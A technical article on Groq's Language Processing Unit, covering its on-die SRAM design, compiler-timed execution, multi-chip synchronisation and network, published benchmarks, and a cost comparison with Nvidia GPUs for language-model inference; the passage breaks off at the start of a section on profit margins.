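# The Groq LPU: An AI Inference Chip That Keeps Its Working Memory on the Die

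## The single chip of 2020 and how it runs a program

The Language Processing Unit (LPU) is a processor that the American company Groq designed to run trained AI models. Most such models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which keep the model in separate memory chips and settle many details of timing while the program runs. An LPU keeps the model's data in fast memory on the chip itself. Before the program runs, a compiler translates the model into machine instructions and schedules each instruction to the exact clock cycle, and the LPU follows that schedule.

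Jonathan Ross and Douglas Wightman, both former Google engineers, founded Groq in 2016. Ross had begun Google's own AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), as a side project, according to Electronic Design's *Groq, Secretive Start-Up Rooted in Google, Hires Top Xilinx Executive*. Groq's first chips came back from the factory in July 2019 under the name Tensor Streaming Processor (TSP). Groq renamed the design during the chatbot boom because few people know that a tensor is an array of numbers, as Blocks and Files (2024) explained.

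### Why memory sets the pace

Inference means running a model after training has fixed its weights, the numbers that determine its output. A language model does this in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once. In decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Ma and Patterson (2026) write in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that arithmetic often limits the speed of prefill, while memory often limits the speed of decode. Each new token requires another pass through the weights. A GPU cannot hold billions of weights next to its arithmetic units, so it has to fetch them all again for each token.

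*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each, which fill 140 GB. For each token, reading the weights at a memory bandwidth of 2 TB/s takes 70 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes about half a millisecond. One user therefore gets at most 14 tokens per second, and the processor spends 99% of its time waiting for data. The example is idealised, since a GPU with that bandwidth holds only 80 GB, but the proportions are right.

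The usual remedy for the waste is batching: the processor reads each weight once and applies it to many conversations. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, puts the simplest case, a single device and short conversations, into one formula:

time per token = the larger of (bytes of weights ÷ memory bandwidth) and (2 × number of weights × batch size ÷ arithmetic rate)

Batch size appears only in the arithmetic term. With the numbers above, 140 conversations can share one reading of the weights before the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. Total throughput then rises from 14 tokens per second to about 2,000, while each user still gets 14. Batching therefore lowers the cost per token, but generating each user's tokens faster requires reading the weights faster.

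The KV cache can't be shared this way. It stores keys and values, which are intermediate results for every earlier token. Each conversation has its own cache, which grows with the conversation's length. DeepSeek R1, a large Chinese model, has 670 GB of weights and adds 1 GB of cache per user at a context of 32,000 tokens, according to *BOOST* (2026). *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the attention step, which reads the cache, stays short of bandwidth at any batch size because the processor has to read every user's cache separately.

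Bandwidth limits how quickly a chip can generate each token, but real systems can be much slower than that limit, so a chip with ten times the bandwidth does not necessarily decode ten times as fast. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) tested models of 7 to 8 billion weights for one user at a time and found that Nvidia's modest L4 reached 81% of its peak bandwidth, while the much faster H100 reached only 27%.

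The choice of memory involves a trade-off between speed and capacity. Static RAM (SRAM) sits on the processor die and typically uses six transistors per bit. Dynamic RAM (DRAM) needs only one transistor and a capacitor, so it fits far more data into the same area, but it sits on separate chips, and moving data from there to the processor takes longer. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is DRAM stacked right beside the processor so that more data can move at once. Ordinary accelerators use SRAM as a scratchpad and refill it from DRAM in chunks, as *Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks* (2025) describes. Groq made SRAM the main memory and left out DRAM, which gave the chip much less capacity. A comparison by TechSpot lists 220 MB on the TSP against 32 GB of HBM on Nvidia's V100, a GPU of the same period. *SPAD* (2025), a proposal for separate prefill and decode chips, rules out on-chip SRAM as decode memory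 because the necessary capacity would cost too much.

### Slices, lanes and streams

The TSP's public description is a conference paper of 2020 by Abts, Ross and colleagues, in *Think Fast*. They start from an ordinary multicore chip, a grid of identical cores, each with its own circuits for fetching instructions, doing arithmetic, reaching memory and exchanging data with its neighbours. Groq's engineers took the same parts and sorted them into columns by function, which they call slices. The chip is symmetrical, with the vector unit in the middle, memory on both sides of it and the matrix units at the outer edges:

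- The memory slices (MEM), 88 of them at 2.5 MiB each, give 220 MiB of SRAM, or about 230 MB.
- The vector unit (VXM) has 16 small arithmetic units per lane, 5,120 in all, for work that goes element by element, such as addition or a change of number format.
- The matrix units (MXM) are four grids of 320 × 320 multipliers. Together they hold 409,600 eight-bit weights and can use every one of them on every cycle.
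- The switch units (SXM) reshape data: they shift, permute and transpose vectors.

Twenty rows of 16 lanes each cut across the columns, for a total of 320 lanes. Each lane carries one element of a vector, so the natural unit of work is a vector of up to 320 elements.

Data moves east or west along 64 streams, 32 in each direction. Each stream carries vectors, which advance by one register on every clock tick. A unit in a vector's path can read it, overwrite it with a result or let it pass. A vector that no unit overwrites eventually drops off the edge of the chip. Each element of a vector is one byte wide, so 32-bit numbers travel on four streams side by side. Abts and colleagues compare the arrangement to a conveyor belt with operators standing along it.

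Instructions travel at right angles to the data. The chip has 144 instruction queues. Each slice is divided into tiles, one per row. An instruction enters its slice at the bottom and moves up one tile per cycle, reaching the top row 19 cycles later. Each row of a vector must lag the row below it by one cycle so that the instruction meets the right 16 elements in each tile.

Groq left caches out of the chip. On a GPU, a read takes around 200 cycles if the data is in the shared cache and around 400 if it has to come from HBM, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, and the programmer cannot be sure which it will be. Groq also left out arbiters, the circuits that decide which of two transfers goes first when both need the same wire. The chip has no branch unit either, as the chip-industry site xpu.pub notes, because a neural network is a fixed sequence of operations with few if-then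 choices. The remaining control logic takes up less than 3% of the chip's area. The compiler does all the planning, and WikiChip Fuse's *Groq Tensor Streaming Processor Delivers 1 PetaOPS of Compute* reported in 2019 that Groq built it before even the prototype hardware.

### Adding two vectors on schedule

Abts and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a sum, Z = X + Y. A conventional processor loops over four instructions, which load a piece of X into a register, load a piece of Y into another, add them, and store the result. At one element per pass, 320 elements take 1,280 instructions, plus those that control the loop. This comparison favors the TSP somewhat, because a server processor with 64-byte vector instructions would need only five passes and 20 instructions for 320 bytes. On a conventional processor, the running time also depends on whether X and Y are in the cache.

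The TSP needs four instructions for the whole vector:

1. Read X: one memory slice puts X on stream S1, heading for the vector unit.
2. Read Y: another slice puts Y on stream S2.
3. Add: as both vectors pass through the vector unit, it adds them and puts the sum on stream S3.
4. Write: a memory slice further along takes the sum off S3 and stores it as Z.

The compiler must time the reads so that X and Y reach the adder together. If X starts 10 registers away and Y starts 14 away, the compiler delays the read of X by putting a four-cycle "no operation" in front of it. "No operation" is probably the most common instruction on the chip. The hardware keeps no record of where a stream came from or where it should go, so if the timing were off by one cycle, the adder would combine whatever was passing at the time.

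For the compiler to plan like this, it needs the duration of every step. Groq's instruction set therefore attaches two numbers to each instruction: the delay before its output appears, and the gap between issuing it and the moment its operands must arrive. The total time for an instruction, up to the point where its result reaches the next unit, is

T = N + d_func + δ

where N is the number of tiles the instruction climbs through, d_func is the delay of the operation itself and δ is the travel time along the stream, one cycle per register. N is 20 for a full-height slice. Take 4 cycles for the operation and 10 for the journey, both invented for illustration, and T = 20 + 4 + 10 = 34 cycles. At the chip's clock of 900 MHz that is about 38 nanoseconds.

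A long computation incurs the 34-cycle delay only once, because a new vector can follow on every cycle. The sample code in *Think Fast* adds two arrays of 1,024 vectors each. With the invented delays, the last result would arrive after 34 + 1,023 = 1,057 cycles, or about 1.2 microseconds, on every run.

The timetable only works if all 144 queues start at the same moment. At the start of a program, every queue but one halts, and the remaining queue broadcasts a signal that releases the others. This takes 35 cycles, after which the units on the chip never need to wait for each other again. A queue that became empty would lose its place in the timetable, so the compiler also schedules the fetching of the program's instructions from memory slices that it sets aside for them.

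### Three bandwidths

Abts and colleagues calculate several memory bandwidths for the LPU, though writers often quote only one. The calculations assume a 1 GHz clock to keep the numbers round, but the chip runs at 900 MHz.

| Where the data flows | Bytes per cycle | Figure in the paper, at 1 GHz | At 900 MHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the SRAM: 88 slices × 2 banks × 320 bytes | 56,320 | 55 TiB/s | 50.7 TB/s |
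| On the streams: 2 directions × 32 streams × 320 lanes | 20,480 | 20 TiB/s | 18.4 TB/s |
| Into the matrix units: 32 streams × 320 lanes | 10,240 | 10 TiB/s | 9.2 TB/s |

The units are slightly inexact (56,320 bytes a billion times a second is 51 TiB, not 55), and the rows cover different portions of the chip. The SRAM figure is for the whole chip. Elsewhere, the paper gives the stream figure as the rate for each half of the memory. The matrix figure looks like a per-half rate too. At 10,240 bytes per cycle, filling all four grids with 409,600 weights would take exactly 40 cycles, yet Abts and colleagues report less than 40 with travel time included. Two halves loading at once would explain the difference.

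The product brief that Groq (2024) published for the same chip, still at 900 MHz, advertises "up to 80" TB/s of on-die bandwidth and gives no derivation. Groq's marketing uses this larger figure. *What is a Language Processing Unit?* compares it with roughly 8 TB/s for a GPU's HBM and concludes that the difference alone makes LPUs up to ten times as fast. The comparison is generous to the LPU. In decode for a single user, each weight is used for one multiplication per token and has to travel on a stream to an arithmetic unit. One chip's streams can deliver weights at somewhere between 9 and 18 TB/s, which is faster than HBM but far less than ten times as fast.

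Dividing memory capacity by bandwidth gives a stronger argument for the design. Even at 9.2 TB/s, a TSP can send the entire contents of its memory to the matrix units in 25 microseconds. A GPU with 80 GB of HBM at 2 TB/s needs 40 milliseconds to read its memory once, 1,600 times as long. These are the minimum times per token for a model that fills each machine's memory. The drawback is that the TSP's memory holds only about 230 MB.

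### The ResNet-50 test

In 2020 Groq was not yet selling a machine for language models. For the paper, its engineers tested the chip on ResNet-50, then the standard benchmark for image classification, whose roughly 25 million weights fit easily on one chip. They measured 20,400 images per second, or about 49 microseconds per image, at a batch size of 1, meaning that each image was processed alone. They took the figures for rival chips from MLPerf, an industry benchmark suite. The Goya chip from Intel's subsidiary Habana took 240 microseconds per image, and the TSP's throughput was 2.5 times that of Google's TPU v3 running large batches. The paper also gives a latency of under 43 microseconds in one place and does not explain why it differs from the 49.

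Moving data into and out of the chip also lowers throughput. In a post on its website, Groq reported 21,700 images per second for an improved version when it counted only the computation, and 18,900 with input and output included.

The TSP's apparent advantage depends mostly on the batch size used for the competing chip. According to a white paper by Groq (2020), Nvidia's V100 classified just over 1,000 images per second at batch size 1, which makes the TSP about 18 times as fast. In its own post, Groq claims only "more than double" the GPU's best throughput. The first comparison is fair for a self-driving car, which cannot wait for a batch of images to accumulate, and the second is fair for a company sorting through an archive of photographs, which can process them in large batches.

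The paper's claim of five times the "computational density" of leading GPUs deserves less weight. Computational density here is operations per second divided by the number of transistors, but the comparison uses 8-bit integer operations for the TSP and 16-bit floating-point operations for the V100. With the 16-bit rate that TechSpot lists for the TSP, 205 trillion operations per second, the factor falls from five to about 1.2.

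The ResNet-50 result applies less directly to language models than the shared phrase "batch size 1" suggests. An image network applies the same small set of weights across the whole picture, so it uses each weight many times even for a single image. In the ResNet-50 test, data streamed through the TSP's matrix units for up to several hundred cycles at a stretch. During decode for one user, a language model uses each weight only once per token. The test showed that the compiler could keep the chip busy on a real network, but it did not cover workloads whose speed is limited by memory bandwidth.

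Abts and colleagues could also predict the speeds of ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 to the cycle without running them, which few processors allow, because both networks only repeat layers that ResNet-50 already has. They predicted 14,300 images per second for ResNet-101 and 10,700 for ResNet-152.

### What the fixed timetable costs

The compiler can schedule only work that is fully specified in advance. The TSP has an instruction for looking up a memory address that depends on the data, but the lookup must take its allotted time whatever the address. Groq gave up optimisations that other chips use, such as skipping multiplications by zero, because they would make the running time vary with the input. The chip also cannot work on several unrelated tasks at once. WikiChip Fuse raised this as a drawback for devices outside the data centre, which often have a handful of small jobs to run at the same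 time. Each new model must also be compiled. By early 2024 that took hours, and getting a Llama model from first access to running service took four to five days, Blocks and Files reported.

Fixed sizes also waste hardware. The layers of ResNet-50 come in powers of two, and a 256 × 256 block of weights fills only 64% of a 320 × 320 grid, so more than a third of the multipliers are idle while it is loaded. Groq's engineers trained a ResNet-50 with wider layers to suit the chip, and its accuracy rose from 75.6% to 77.2% with the same running time. This helps only customers who are willing to retrain their models.

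Memory capacity was the harder limit. BERT, a prominent language model when the paper appeared, had 110 million weights, which take up 220 MB at two bytes each. That is nearly all of a TSP's memory, leaving little room for the program and data. According to xpu.pub, BERT fitted comfortably into a server with eight of the chips, and Groq had built 16 links into each TSP so that several chips could share a model.

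## How many chips work as one machine: the network of 2022

Each TSP has 220 MiB of memory, so even a small language model needs dozens of them. The weights of Llama 2 7B, a 7-billion-weight model that Meta released in 2023, take up 12.6 GiB at two bytes each. Storing them takes 59 chips, not counting the KV cache. The chips have to exchange intermediate results for every token, so the compiler must schedule traffic between chips as well as within them.

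An ordinary data-centre network would break the schedule. Its routers queue packets that need the same wire, signal senders to slow down when the queues fill, and resend packets that arrive damaged, so arrival times depend partly on other traffic. GPUs can wait for late data, but a TSP cannot. *TauLang* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on programming chips of this type, adds that the hardware would not report the resulting error.

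*A Software-defined Tensor Streaming Multiprocessor for Large-scale Machine Learning* (Abts, Kimmell and colleagues, 2022) describes Groq's solution, a network on which the compiler schedules every transfer in advance.

### Keeping the clocks together

On a single chip, one signal starts all the instruction queues on the same cycle. Separate chips have separate clocks, which run at slightly different rates, and the delay along a cable varies a little too. Groq synchronises the chips in four steps:

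1. **Measure the delay.** Every chip has a hardware-aligned counter, which runs through 252 values and starts again. One round, called an epoch, lasts 280 nanoseconds at 900 MHz. A chip sends its counter value to a neighbour, which sends it straight back, and the first chip subtracts it from its current count. Groq's engineers did this 100,000 times on each of seven links. The averages were all about 217 cycles, with a standard deviation under 3 and extremes of 209 and 228. The paper calls the result the link latency and does not say whether it has been halved to allow for the return trip.
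2. **Align the counters.** One chip in each pair acts as the parent and regularly sends its counter value to the other, the child. The child adds the link latency and compares the sum with its own counter. Suppose the parent sends 100 and the latency is 217. The child's counter should then read 317, which wraps around to 65. If it reads 68, the child gradually moves it back by three. A tree of such pairs covers the whole machine.
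3. **Start together.** An instruction called DESKEW pauses a unit until the counter next wraps around. The child checks at the start of each epoch for a vector from its parent. The parent executes DESKEW and sends that vector at the start of an epoch. It arrives within 217 cycles or so, and both chips begin the program at the start of the next epoch. Each further level of the tree adds an epoch, so three levels take 756 cycles, or 0.84 microseconds.
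4. **Correct the drift.** A second counter follows the chip's own clock without correction, so the gap between the two counters shows how far the clock has drifted. The instruction RUNTIME_DESKEW pauses the chip for a set number of cycles, adjusted by that gap. With a set pause of 20 cycles, a chip whose clock is three cycles ahead pauses for 23. All chips execute the instruction at the same point in the program, at a cost of about one epoch.

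The chips are still not synchronized to the exact cycle, because the delay on the links varies by a few cycles. Abts and colleagues write of maintaining "the illusion" of a machine in lockstep. The links have small buffers where they meet the chip's core, and the compiler presumably schedules each receive instruction late enough for the slowest arrival. Abts and colleagues do not report how often a long program has to stop for RUNTIME_DESKEW.

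### Sending data without routers

Groq connected the chips directly to each other, so every TSP also works as a switch that forwards vectors to other chips. Abts and colleagues explain the scheduling with four chips, A, B, C and D. A can reach D through either B or C, and the two routes are equally short. Suppose A and B both have data for D. In a conventional network, A may send its data through B, where it competes with B's own data for the link to D. A switches to the route through C only after B signals it to hold back. Groq's compiler has the full list of transfers before the program runs, so it sends A's data through C from the start.

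The method requires a traffic pattern that does not depend on the data. Abts and colleagues say that most of their intended workloads meet this condition.

A conventional processor that needs data from another machine sends a request and waits for the reply. The schedule lets a TSP send the data at a set time without a request, which saves half of the round trip. The schedule also removes the need for the flag that GPUs use to mark data as complete when they share results through memory. Each 320-byte vector travels in a 328-byte packet, an overhead of 2.5%.

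For a large tensor, the compiler can use several routes at once. In a group of eight fully connected chips, it can send some vectors over the direct link and others through the remaining six chips. Each detour adds a hop, and in the paper's analysis tensors smaller than 8 kB gained nothing from it. The threshold is plausible. A link carries 100 gigabits per second, so 8 kB takes about 0.65 microseconds to send, close to the 0.72 microseconds that the paper allows for a hop. (That allowance is three times the measured link latency, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

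Groq's links use forward error correction to repair damaged data, because a resent packet would arrive late. The sender adds redundant bits that let the receiver correct small errors. If the damage is too great to repair, the system runs the entire inference again. If the error recurs, the software moves the job to other hardware until someone replaces the faulty part. Every rack has a spare node for this, which takes up 11% of the hardware, though a system of 33 nodes could share one spare and reduce this to 3%. Abts and colleagues give no error rate, so the time lost to these reruns is unknown. It should grow with the size of the machine, since one uncorrectable error anywhere restarts the work on every chip.

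### From eight chips to 10,440

The wiring follows a pattern called Dragonfly, in which chips form tightly connected groups and every group has a direct link to every other. The smallest group is a node, a server with eight TSPs. Each TSP uses seven links to reach the other chips in its node and four to reach other nodes. A node therefore has 32 outside links, one for each of 32 other nodes. This allows a system of 33 nodes, or 264 chips, with 56 GiB of SRAM. A vector needs at most three hops: one to the chip in its own node that is linked to the destination node, one between the nodes, and one within the destination node.

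Larger systems are built from racks of nine nodes, or 72 chips. Each rack has 288 ports for links between nodes. Half of these connect nodes within the rack, with two links between each pair, and the other 144 connect to other racks. With one link to each of the other racks, the largest system has 145 racks, or 10,440 chips. It has about 2.4 TB of SRAM and at most five hops between any two chips.

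The design allows up to 10,440 chips, but Abts and colleagues report no tests on a machine of that size. They say all of its memory can be accessed in under 3 microseconds, but five hops at 0.72 microseconds each would take 3.6 microseconds.

The paper calls the combined SRAM a "global memory", but to be fast, each chip has to keep its own share of a model's weights and send only intermediate results to other chips. A chip's 11 links together carry less than 140 GB/s in each direction, while its internal streams carry at least 9 TB/s. Beyond 264 chips, the bandwidth available for traffic across the whole system falls from about 50 GB/s per chip to 14. A TSP that had to fetch its weights from other chips would therefore get them more slowly than a GPU reads its HBM.

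### Groq's own tests

To test whether the timing was predictable, Groq's engineers ran BERT-Large, a version of BERT with about 340 million weights, 24,240 times on four chips in one node. Of these runs, 99% finished in under 1,225 microseconds and all finished within 1,300. Most were within 2% of the time the compiler had predicted. Abts and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to PCIe, the standard connection between the chips and their host server. This is good evidence for predictability, at least over direct links within a node. The test included no rival system, so it does not show whether these times were fast.

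The comparison with GPUs used all-reduce, an operation in which every chip contributes a partial result and receives the total. Eight TSPs beat eight of Nvidia's A100 GPUs on small tensors, even though the A100s had more bandwidth between them. On large tensors, the TSPs matched the A100s only after the engineers scaled the A100 results down to the bandwidth of a TSP. In their Hot Chips talk, *The Groq Software-defined Scale-out Tensor Streaming Multiprocessor*, Abts, Kim and colleagues (2022) said the A100 system had about three times the bandwidth, so without that scaling the GPUs would move large tensors roughly three times as fast. Small tensors matter more for decode with one user, because the vector that passes from layer to layer for each token is only 8 kB in Llama 2 7B.

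Groq also reported linear scaling for BERT, with 16 chips performing 16 times as much arithmetic per second as one. But the model also grew, from 6 BERT layers on one chip to 96 on sixteen. The result shows that the links between chips did not slow them down, but it does not show that more chips make a given model answer faster. Ling (2022), in *Software-defined Hardware with Groq's Tensor Streaming Processor*, explains that the chips in this test formed a pipeline, each running its own layers and passing the result to the next. Four chips can then work on four inputs at once, but each input still has to pass through all four. Ling, who led Groq's software work, also listed multi-chip compilation as "available soon", so customers could not yet split their own models this way.

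Adding chips helped less when the problem size was fixed. The test was Cholesky factorisation, a standard step in solving systems of equations, which is hard to divide among chips because each step needs the result of the one before. Two chips were 1.2 times as fast as one, four were 1.4 times as fast, and eight were 1.5 times as fast. The paper nevertheless claims good scaling, from 14.9 trillion operations per second on four chips to 22.4 trillion on eight. That is a gain of 50%, but the speedups imply a gain of about 7%, and the paper does not explain the difference.

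The boldest claim by Abts and colleagues is that TSPs multiply very large matrices with over 100 times the throughput of a cluster of 432 Nvidia V100s. They acknowledge that the TSPs used 16-bit numbers and the GPUs 64-bit ones. A V100 is about 16 times as fast at 16-bit matrix arithmetic as at 64-bit. The factor of 100 also looks impossible, because the largest TSP cluster in the comparison had 300 chips, each with a peak of 188 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Together they could reach about 56,000 trillion, only 20 times the GPU cluster's 2,800 trillion. The TSP results also assume that the matrices arrive over PCIe in the most favourable order.

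### Measurements at Argonne

Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, has a full rack that outside researchers can use. The rack has nine nodes and 72 chips, according to the *System Overview* from ALCF, the laboratory's computing facility. In *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators*, Usami, Vishwanath and Bethel (2026) ran Llama 2 7B on the rack, using a compiled program that Groq supplied, and on a single A100 with 40 GB of memory.

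| | GroqRack (72 chips) | One A100 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first token, 100-token prompt | 252 ms | 17 ms |
| Time to first token, 1,600-token prompt | 4,072 ms | 104 ms |
| Time per output token, one user | 3 ms | 12–14 ms |
| Tokens per second, one user | 328–336 | 73–84 |
| Tokens per second, 32 users | not supported | 553–2,144 |

The rack generated each user's tokens about four times as fast as the A100, and its speed hardly changed with the length of the text. The A100 had higher total throughput once it served more than four users at a time. Its lead was smallest with long texts, when the KV caches of 32 users no longer fitted in its memory.

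A fourfold gain is modest for 72 chips, since by the manufacturers' figures the rack has 3,600 times the memory bandwidth of the A100. Usami and colleagues do not break down the 3 milliseconds. If the chips work one after another, as in a pipeline, only one chip's bandwidth counts at any moment. By a rough calculation, reading all the weights at 9.2 TB/s would then take about 1.5 milliseconds, half of the measured time. After each token, a host processor also has to choose the next one and broadcast it to the other nodes.

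The rack had only enough memory to serve one user. The weights and one full-length KV cache take up 14.6 GiB of the 15.4 GiB available, so a second cache would not fit. Groq's product brief for the rack (2024) lists 64 working chips and one redundant node, but the model uses that node too. Even with more memory, batching would be awkward because a TSP has no branch instructions, so a program compiled for four users cannot run with three.

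Prefill was slow because the program processed the prompt one token at a time, as if it were decoding. For a 1,600-token prompt and a 100-token answer, the measurements imply about 4.4 seconds on the rack and 1.4 on the A100. This limitation comes from the program Groq supplied, and a different one might do better. Usami and colleagues also calculated how a combined system would perform, though they did not build one. The A100 would handle prefill and then send the KV cache to the rack for decode. Even over an ordinary 25-gigabit network, the combination would beat the GPU alone unless the prompt was more than about 40 to 50 times as long as the answer.

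Golden, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The xPU-athalon*, also had access to a GroqRack. In their tests of single operations, Groq's hardware multiplied matrices up to 14 times as fast as Nvidia's H100. They then modelled decode for Llama 3.1 70B, a model ten times the size of Llama 2 7B, with one user and a very long context. Groq offered one of the best combinations of speed and energy when they assumed that communication between chips took no time, but not when they modelled communication realistically. This result was calculated rather than measured, but it suggests that a fixed timetable does not make the network's delays negligible.

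Both groups depended on programs that Groq's engineers had compiled by hand. Golden and colleagues needed about a year and a half to get a Llama model running and could not run variants of it. Compiling a model could take more than 75 minutes, and the time grew in proportion to the number of chips. ALCF's user guide, *Running Llama-2 7B on the Groqrack*, warns that the command that brings up the links between chips can be "fragile". If it fails while no other job is running, an administrator has to reset the cards.

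## The 576-chip language-model service of 2024: speed and cost

Llama 2 70B has ten times as many weights as the model that ran on Argonne's single rack, so Groq joined eight racks of 72 chips, 576 in all, to run it. Jonathan Ross, by then Groq's chief executive, said in The Next Platform's *Groq Says It Can Deploy 1 Million AI Inference Chips* that customers had shown "zero interest" until the company could demonstrate a large language model in the autumn of 2023. Groq then opened its machines to developers over the internet and set a price per token, so it had to compete on cost as well as speed.

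### From 100 to 500 tokens per second

AIwire's *Groq Achieves Doubling of Llama-2 70B LLM Inference Performance in 3 Weeks* (2023) reports that Groq announced 100 tokens per second per user on Llama 2 70B in the summer of 2023 and, three weeks later, more than 240. In November Groq (2023) raised the figure to more than 300. The Next Platform's *The Battle Begins For AI Inference Compute In The Datacenter* gives the exact result for the 576-chip system as 315.06.

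Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, tests public AI services every three hours with prompts of about 100 tokens and answers of about 200. Groq (2024) reported in February that the firm's first result for Groq was 241 tokens per second, while Groq's internal tests showed 300. A few days later the developer Matt Shumer posted that Groq was serving Mixtral 8x7B, a model from the French company Mistral, at nearly 500. VentureBeat described the rush of users that followed. Groq quoted further results from Artificial Analysis in April and again for Llama 3.3. The figures for 2025 are Groq's advertised speeds, as listed in Sacra's company profile, *Groq*.

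| Date | Model | Tokens per second, one user | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Llama 2 70B | over 240 | Groq |
| Autumn 2023 | Llama 2 70B | 315 | Groq |
| February 2024 | Llama 2 70B | 241 | Artificial Analysis |
| February 2024 | Mixtral 8x7B | nearly 500 | Matt Shumer |
| April 2024 | Llama 3 8B | 877 | Artificial Analysis |
| April 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 284 | Artificial Analysis |
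| December 2024 | Llama 3.3 70B | 276 | Artificial Analysis |
| 2025 | Qwen 3 32B | 662 | Groq |
| 2025 | gpt-oss-120B | over 500 | Groq |

Groq's speed on models with 70 billion weights hardly changed after the autumn of 2023, while rivals caught up. In 2024, Cerebras, which makes a processor the size of a silicon wafer and also keeps the model in SRAM, offered 450 tokens per second on Llama 3.1 70B. Cerebras said Groq reached 250 on the same model, and only by using 8-bit weights where Cerebras used 16-bit ones.

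### Ten times as fast as what?

Groq claimed ten times the speed of an Nvidia GPU at a tenth of the cost, Blocks and Files reported in January 2024. The speed claim rests on Ross's statement that a typical Nvidia system was "lucky" to reach 10 to 30 tokens per second on Llama 2 70B. Groq's comparison used a server with eight H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time. *Groq Inference Tokenomics* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, put the same hardware at about 280 tokens per second per user on Mixtral. It estimated nearly 420 with speculative decoding, in which a less computationally demanding method drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together.

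Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains eight alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and uses only two of them for any one token. Mixtral therefore uses about 12.9 billion of its 47 billion weights per token, while Llama 2 70B uses all 70 billion. If speed is inversely proportional to the number of weights used, 280 tokens per second on Mixtral corresponds to about 52 on Llama 2 70B, or roughly 100 with the 8-bit weights that Groq used. Both figures are well above Ross's range.

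Groq's 500 tokens per second on Mixtral was 1.8 times the H100 server's 280 and 1.2 times its 420. Groq's lead was larger in comparisons between public services. A co-creator of Artificial Analysis called its 241 tokens per second on Llama 2 70B "more than double" the speed of other providers. Groq advertised a lead of up to 18 times in a benchmark from the software company Anyscale, a figure that compares it with the slowest service. GPU providers were slow partly by choice. Patel and Nishball explain that none of them offered a service tuned for speed, because they saw no market for tokens at ten times the price.

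### Room for 72 conversations

A rough estimate of how many people could share the 576 chips starts with the size of Mixtral's weights. Willison (2023), in *Mixtral of experts*, gives the download size as 87 GB, which is about 93 GB if he was counting in binary units. The larger figure matches 47 billion weights at two bytes each. At 230 MB per chip, the weights alone fill 406 chips.

Each conversation also needs its KV cache. Mixtral has 32 layers, and in each one it stores a key and a value for eight attention heads, with 128 numbers per head:

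2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes per token

A conversation of 4,096 tokens therefore takes 0.54 GB, the memory of 2.3 LPUs.

| | 576 LPUs | Two H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Total memory | 132 GB | 160 GB |
| Left after the weights | 39 GB | 67 GB |
| Conversations of 4,096 tokens | 72 | 124 |

These are upper limits, since programs and intermediate results need memory too. Shorter conversations would raise both numbers, and 8-bit weights would help the LPUs more than the GPUs. Still, two GPUs can hold more conversations than eight racks of LPUs. A mixture-of-experts model makes poor use of the LPU's memory, because all 47 billion weights occupy expensive SRAM while each token uses little more than a quarter of them.

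### How fast the weights can reach the arithmetic

A similar estimate gives an upper limit on speed. Mixtral uses 12.9 billion weights for each token, which take up 25.8 GB at two bytes each. If the chips work as a pipeline, with one chip at a time reading weights at 9.2 TB/s, each token takes at least 2.8 milliseconds, so the maximum speed is about 360 tokens per second.

Shumer saw nearly 500 tokens per second. Smaller weights could explain that, since 8-bit weights would double the ceiling on speed, but they cannot explain the 241 tokens per second that Artificial Analysis measured for Llama 2 70B. That model needs 140 GB at 16 bits and the 576 chips hold only 132 GB, so Groq had to use smaller weights, and The Next Platform confirms that the test ran at 8 bits. At that size the weights take up 70 GB, and reading them at 9.2 TB/s takes 7.6 milliseconds, which allows only about 130 tokens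 per second.

Groq must therefore have had several chips working on each layer at once. Groq's slides for a November 2024 workshop show a group of about eight chips for each layer, which split its weight matrices between them and then combine their partial results (Groq, 2024). Eight chips reading together would raise the ceiling for Llama 2 70B to about 1,050 tokens per second, more than three times Groq's best result. This ceiling leaves out the time the chips spend exchanging results, which probably accounts for much of the gap.

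### SemiAnalysis on the cost of a token

Patel and Nishball published their analysis on 21 February 2024, within days of Shumer's post. They accepted that Groq was fast and asked how much that speed cost.

Groq charged $0.27 per million tokens for Mixtral, less than a third of what Mistral itself charged. Several GPU services charged similar prices. SemiAnalysis had earlier called this competition a "race to the bottom" funded mainly by venture capital. It estimated that a GPU service running Mixtral at 16 bits needed a batch size of at least 64 to make a profit. Because Groq was trying to raise money, Patel and Nishball wondered whether its price reflected its costs or was a subsidy to win attention.

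They next compared the cost of the chips. Groq used an old 14-nanometre process, and a wafer probably cost it less than $6,000. Nvidia paid about $16,000 for a wafer of H100s, plus $1,150 per chip for HBM and an additional amount for the packaging that joins the memory to the chip. Based on the chip sizes they give, a standard wafer fits roughly 73 LPUs or 63 H100s. Excluding defects and packaging, an LPU therefore costs about $80 and an H100 with its memory about $1,400. At those prices, 576 LPUs cost about $47,000 and eight H100s about $11,000, so Groq's system has to produce about four times as many tokens to match the GPUs' silicon cost per token.

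Whether it can do so depends on how the owner runs the GPUs. Patel and Nishball assumed that Groq would process conversations in batches of three, a feature they had heard was a week away. Against eight H100s tuned for speed, they found that Groq won clearly on silicon cost per token. If that server gives a single user 420 tokens per second, Groq needs only four users at 500 each to beat it. Against H100s tuned for throughput, Groq lost by about a factor of ten because it had too little memory for the KV caches of large batches.

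The silicon is only part of the system's cost. A server with eight H100s needs two ordinary processors (CPUs), while Groq's 576 chips came with 144 CPUs and 144 TB of ordinary RAM. At an assumed $3 per gigabyte, that RAM would cost more than $430,000, about nine times as much as the LPU silicon. That is also more than the $350,000 that Patel and Nishball allow for a complete H100 server. The LPUs do not run models from this RAM, so Groq could presumably have installed much less. For the system as built, though, the low cost of the chips is a poor guide to the cost of a token.

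### Whose profit margin counts

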